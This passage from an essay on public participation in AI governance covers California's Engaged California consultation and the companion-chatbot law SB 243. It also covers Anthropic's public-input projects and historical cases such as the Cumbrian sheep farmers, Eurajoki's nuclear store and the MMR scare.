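- setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely.

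None of these is specifically about jobs, although the state had asked about work. One participant wanted developers to test models for bias before releasing them, and another wanted companies to "open up their black box". People apparently widened the question when given the chance, which respondents to a multiple-choice poll cannot do.

Evidence that the state adopted anything as a result is harder to find. The announcement promises only that the recommendations will "help guide" policy. Governor Gavin Newsom had already ordered new safety rules in September, in response to alarm over rogue AI incidents, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) records that he signed new protections for workers on 30 September. His advisers could have read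 the online answers by then, but the residents' report came out two weeks later.

The programme's organisers knew about some of its weaknesses. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a partner in the programme, reviewed an earlier pilot on recovery from the Los Angeles fires. It praised the state's responsiveness but said the programme still had to ensure representativeness, deeper deliberation and accountability. A bill in the California Legislature, AB 2103, proposed criteria for choosing topics, a ban on outside funders helping to choose them, and yearly reports on what had happened to earlier recommendations. The reporting requirement is the most useful of these, because it would force officials to say which recommendations they had ignored.

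Even if outside funders were barred, the state would still have a financial interest in AI. Walters (2026), in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*, points out that the politicians trying to get tougher on AI also depend on the proceeds of AI stocks to support the state budget. Whoever sets the question can also leave out an option, such as not using AI. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making*, complains that too many state leaders ask how to use an AI system before deciding whether to use it at all.

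Companies have consulted the public too. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result, and later added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. This effect is small but traceable from the participants to the product. Anthropic's later project, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, was far bigger but less closely tied to a decision. An AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears, which left out people who avoid Claude or have never heard of it.

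### Parents against chatbots

In 2025, legislators in California and the drafters of Europe's Code of Practice concentrated on weapons, hacking and loss of control. The harm a chatbot might do to a lonely teenager did not fit easily into any of these categories, and bereaved parents did much to put it on the agenda.

In September 2025, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, who were both suing chatbot companies over their sons' deaths, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. The parents of children with croup had to infer what their children had breathed, but the Raines had months of their son's conversations with ChatGPT and could show politicians what it had written to him.

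OpenAI introduced parental controls by the end of that month. In October, Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that Garcia had supported. The law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI. It also lets injured people sue. Two weeks earlier, Newsom had signed SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk would not cover the death of either boy.

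The parents did not achieve this alone. State senator Steve Padilla had introduced the bill in January, and journalists and child safety groups had taken up the subject. The parents still needed the companies' records to find out how common the harm was. OpenAI did not publish its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning until late October, after the hearing. California has continued to legislate on the subject, and the governor's 2026 list of AI measures includes Adam's Law, which covers companion chatbots that children use.

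Other victims are less likely to get a hearing through campaigns. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and AI that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. The committee notes that people are often unaware that AI is being used in a way that affects them. A prisoner who doesn't know he has been profiled has no transcript to take to a senator, and fewer voters will sympathise with him. If governments wait for campaigns, they will hear mostly about harms to people whose relatives have evidence and can argue their case well.

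### Does wider participation give better definitions?

There is some direct evidence that public involvement can improve decisions. In 2002 Thomas Beierle, an American policy researcher, reviewed 239 case studies of public involvement in environmental decisions and found that participants had improved most of the decisions, for instance by contributing information or new ideas. His review relied on the accounts of whoever wrote up each case, and people may prefer to write about successes. Still, it is evidence against the idea that lay people mainly hinder such decisions.

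One way the public can help define a risk is through local knowledge. In the introduction to Beck's book, Lash and Wynne describe sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after rain from the Chernobyl cloud had left radioactive caesium on their hills. The government expected its first restrictions on selling sheep to last three weeks, but it didn't lift the final ones until 2012. The farmers knew their land, while the government's scientists had relied on knowledge of clay soils, which hold caesium fast, and the hills were largely peat.

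Many of the farmers suspected that some of the contamination came from the nearby nuclear plant at Sellafield, but they were reluctant to say so because their relatives and friends worked there. Officials would have been wrong to take their silence for trust. A pollster could make the same mistake in a town that depends on a data centre.

Participation also matters where the disagreement is about values. In Anthropic's survey, 48 per cent of respondents named curing diseases among their three greatest hopes for AI, and 44 per cent chose putting safety before growth as one of the best ways to make sure AI benefits humanity. The same person can want both, and while an expert can try to estimate how long a safety rule would delay a cure, whether the delay is worth it depends on what people value.

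Another way to give the public a say is to require its consent. In 2000 the council of Eurajoki in Finland, which had the power to refuse, voted 20 to 7 to accept a permanent store for nuclear waste, and Finland built it. The US Congress chose Yucca Mountain for the same purpose in 1987 over Nevada's objections, and the project stalled. Eurajoki already had a nuclear power station, so its residents may have been unusually willing. But the power to refuse also gives people a reason to believe that their answer counts.

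The case against public participation also includes a campaign by parents. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Much like the croup parents, British parents formed groups, compared their children's histories, read research papers and accused officials of hiding the harm. But they were wrong about the vaccine. Danish researchers followed more than 530,000 children and found autism no more common among the vaccinated. Meanwhile, the share of English two-year-olds who had received the vaccine fell from about 92 to 80 per cent, and measles came back.

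Someone had to compare exposed and unexposed children to tell the two movements apart, because both looked equally sincere and well organised. This is a good reason to let affected people decide what researchers investigate, but not what the researchers find. Beck saw part of the danger when he wrote that political players exploit panic.

Organised groups can also take over a consultation. In 2017 American regulators invited comments on internet rules and received more than 22 million, of which New York's attorney general later found nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them, and a college student on the other side had sent 7.7 million. Language models have since made convincing comments much easier to write.

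A lottery prevents this only if it draws from everyone. Suppose 200 people in a town of 10,000 feel very strongly about AI, and half of them volunteer for a discussion, along with one in a hundred of the other 9,800. That makes 100 keen volunteers and 98 others, so a lottery among the volunteers will give about half the seats to 2 per cent of the town. California wanted its discussion groups to reflect the state's workforce. Organisers can adjust for age or occupation, but adjusting for strength of feeling is much harder. Inviting people at random and paying them to come would help, because some people who would never have signed up would then take part.

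Even a perfect sample of Californians would leave out most of the people at risk. The governor counts 33 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state, but a Kenyan affected by their models could not take part in Engaged California. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI developers and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign calls for making community assemblies and global deliberation central to international AI governance. These proposals come much closer to what Beck had in mind, but an assembly independent of governments also lacks a government's power to make a company obey it.

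No assembly can include people who are not yet born, and present voters may neglect them. Beck called voters generally too short-sighted to wait for the long-run benefits that economists promise. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about 15 dollars in later damage. If voters treat AI the same way, they will press for action on harms that have already happened, and safety researchers will struggle to win support for preventing new ones. Developers under pressure to release their next model have little reason to be more patient than voters.
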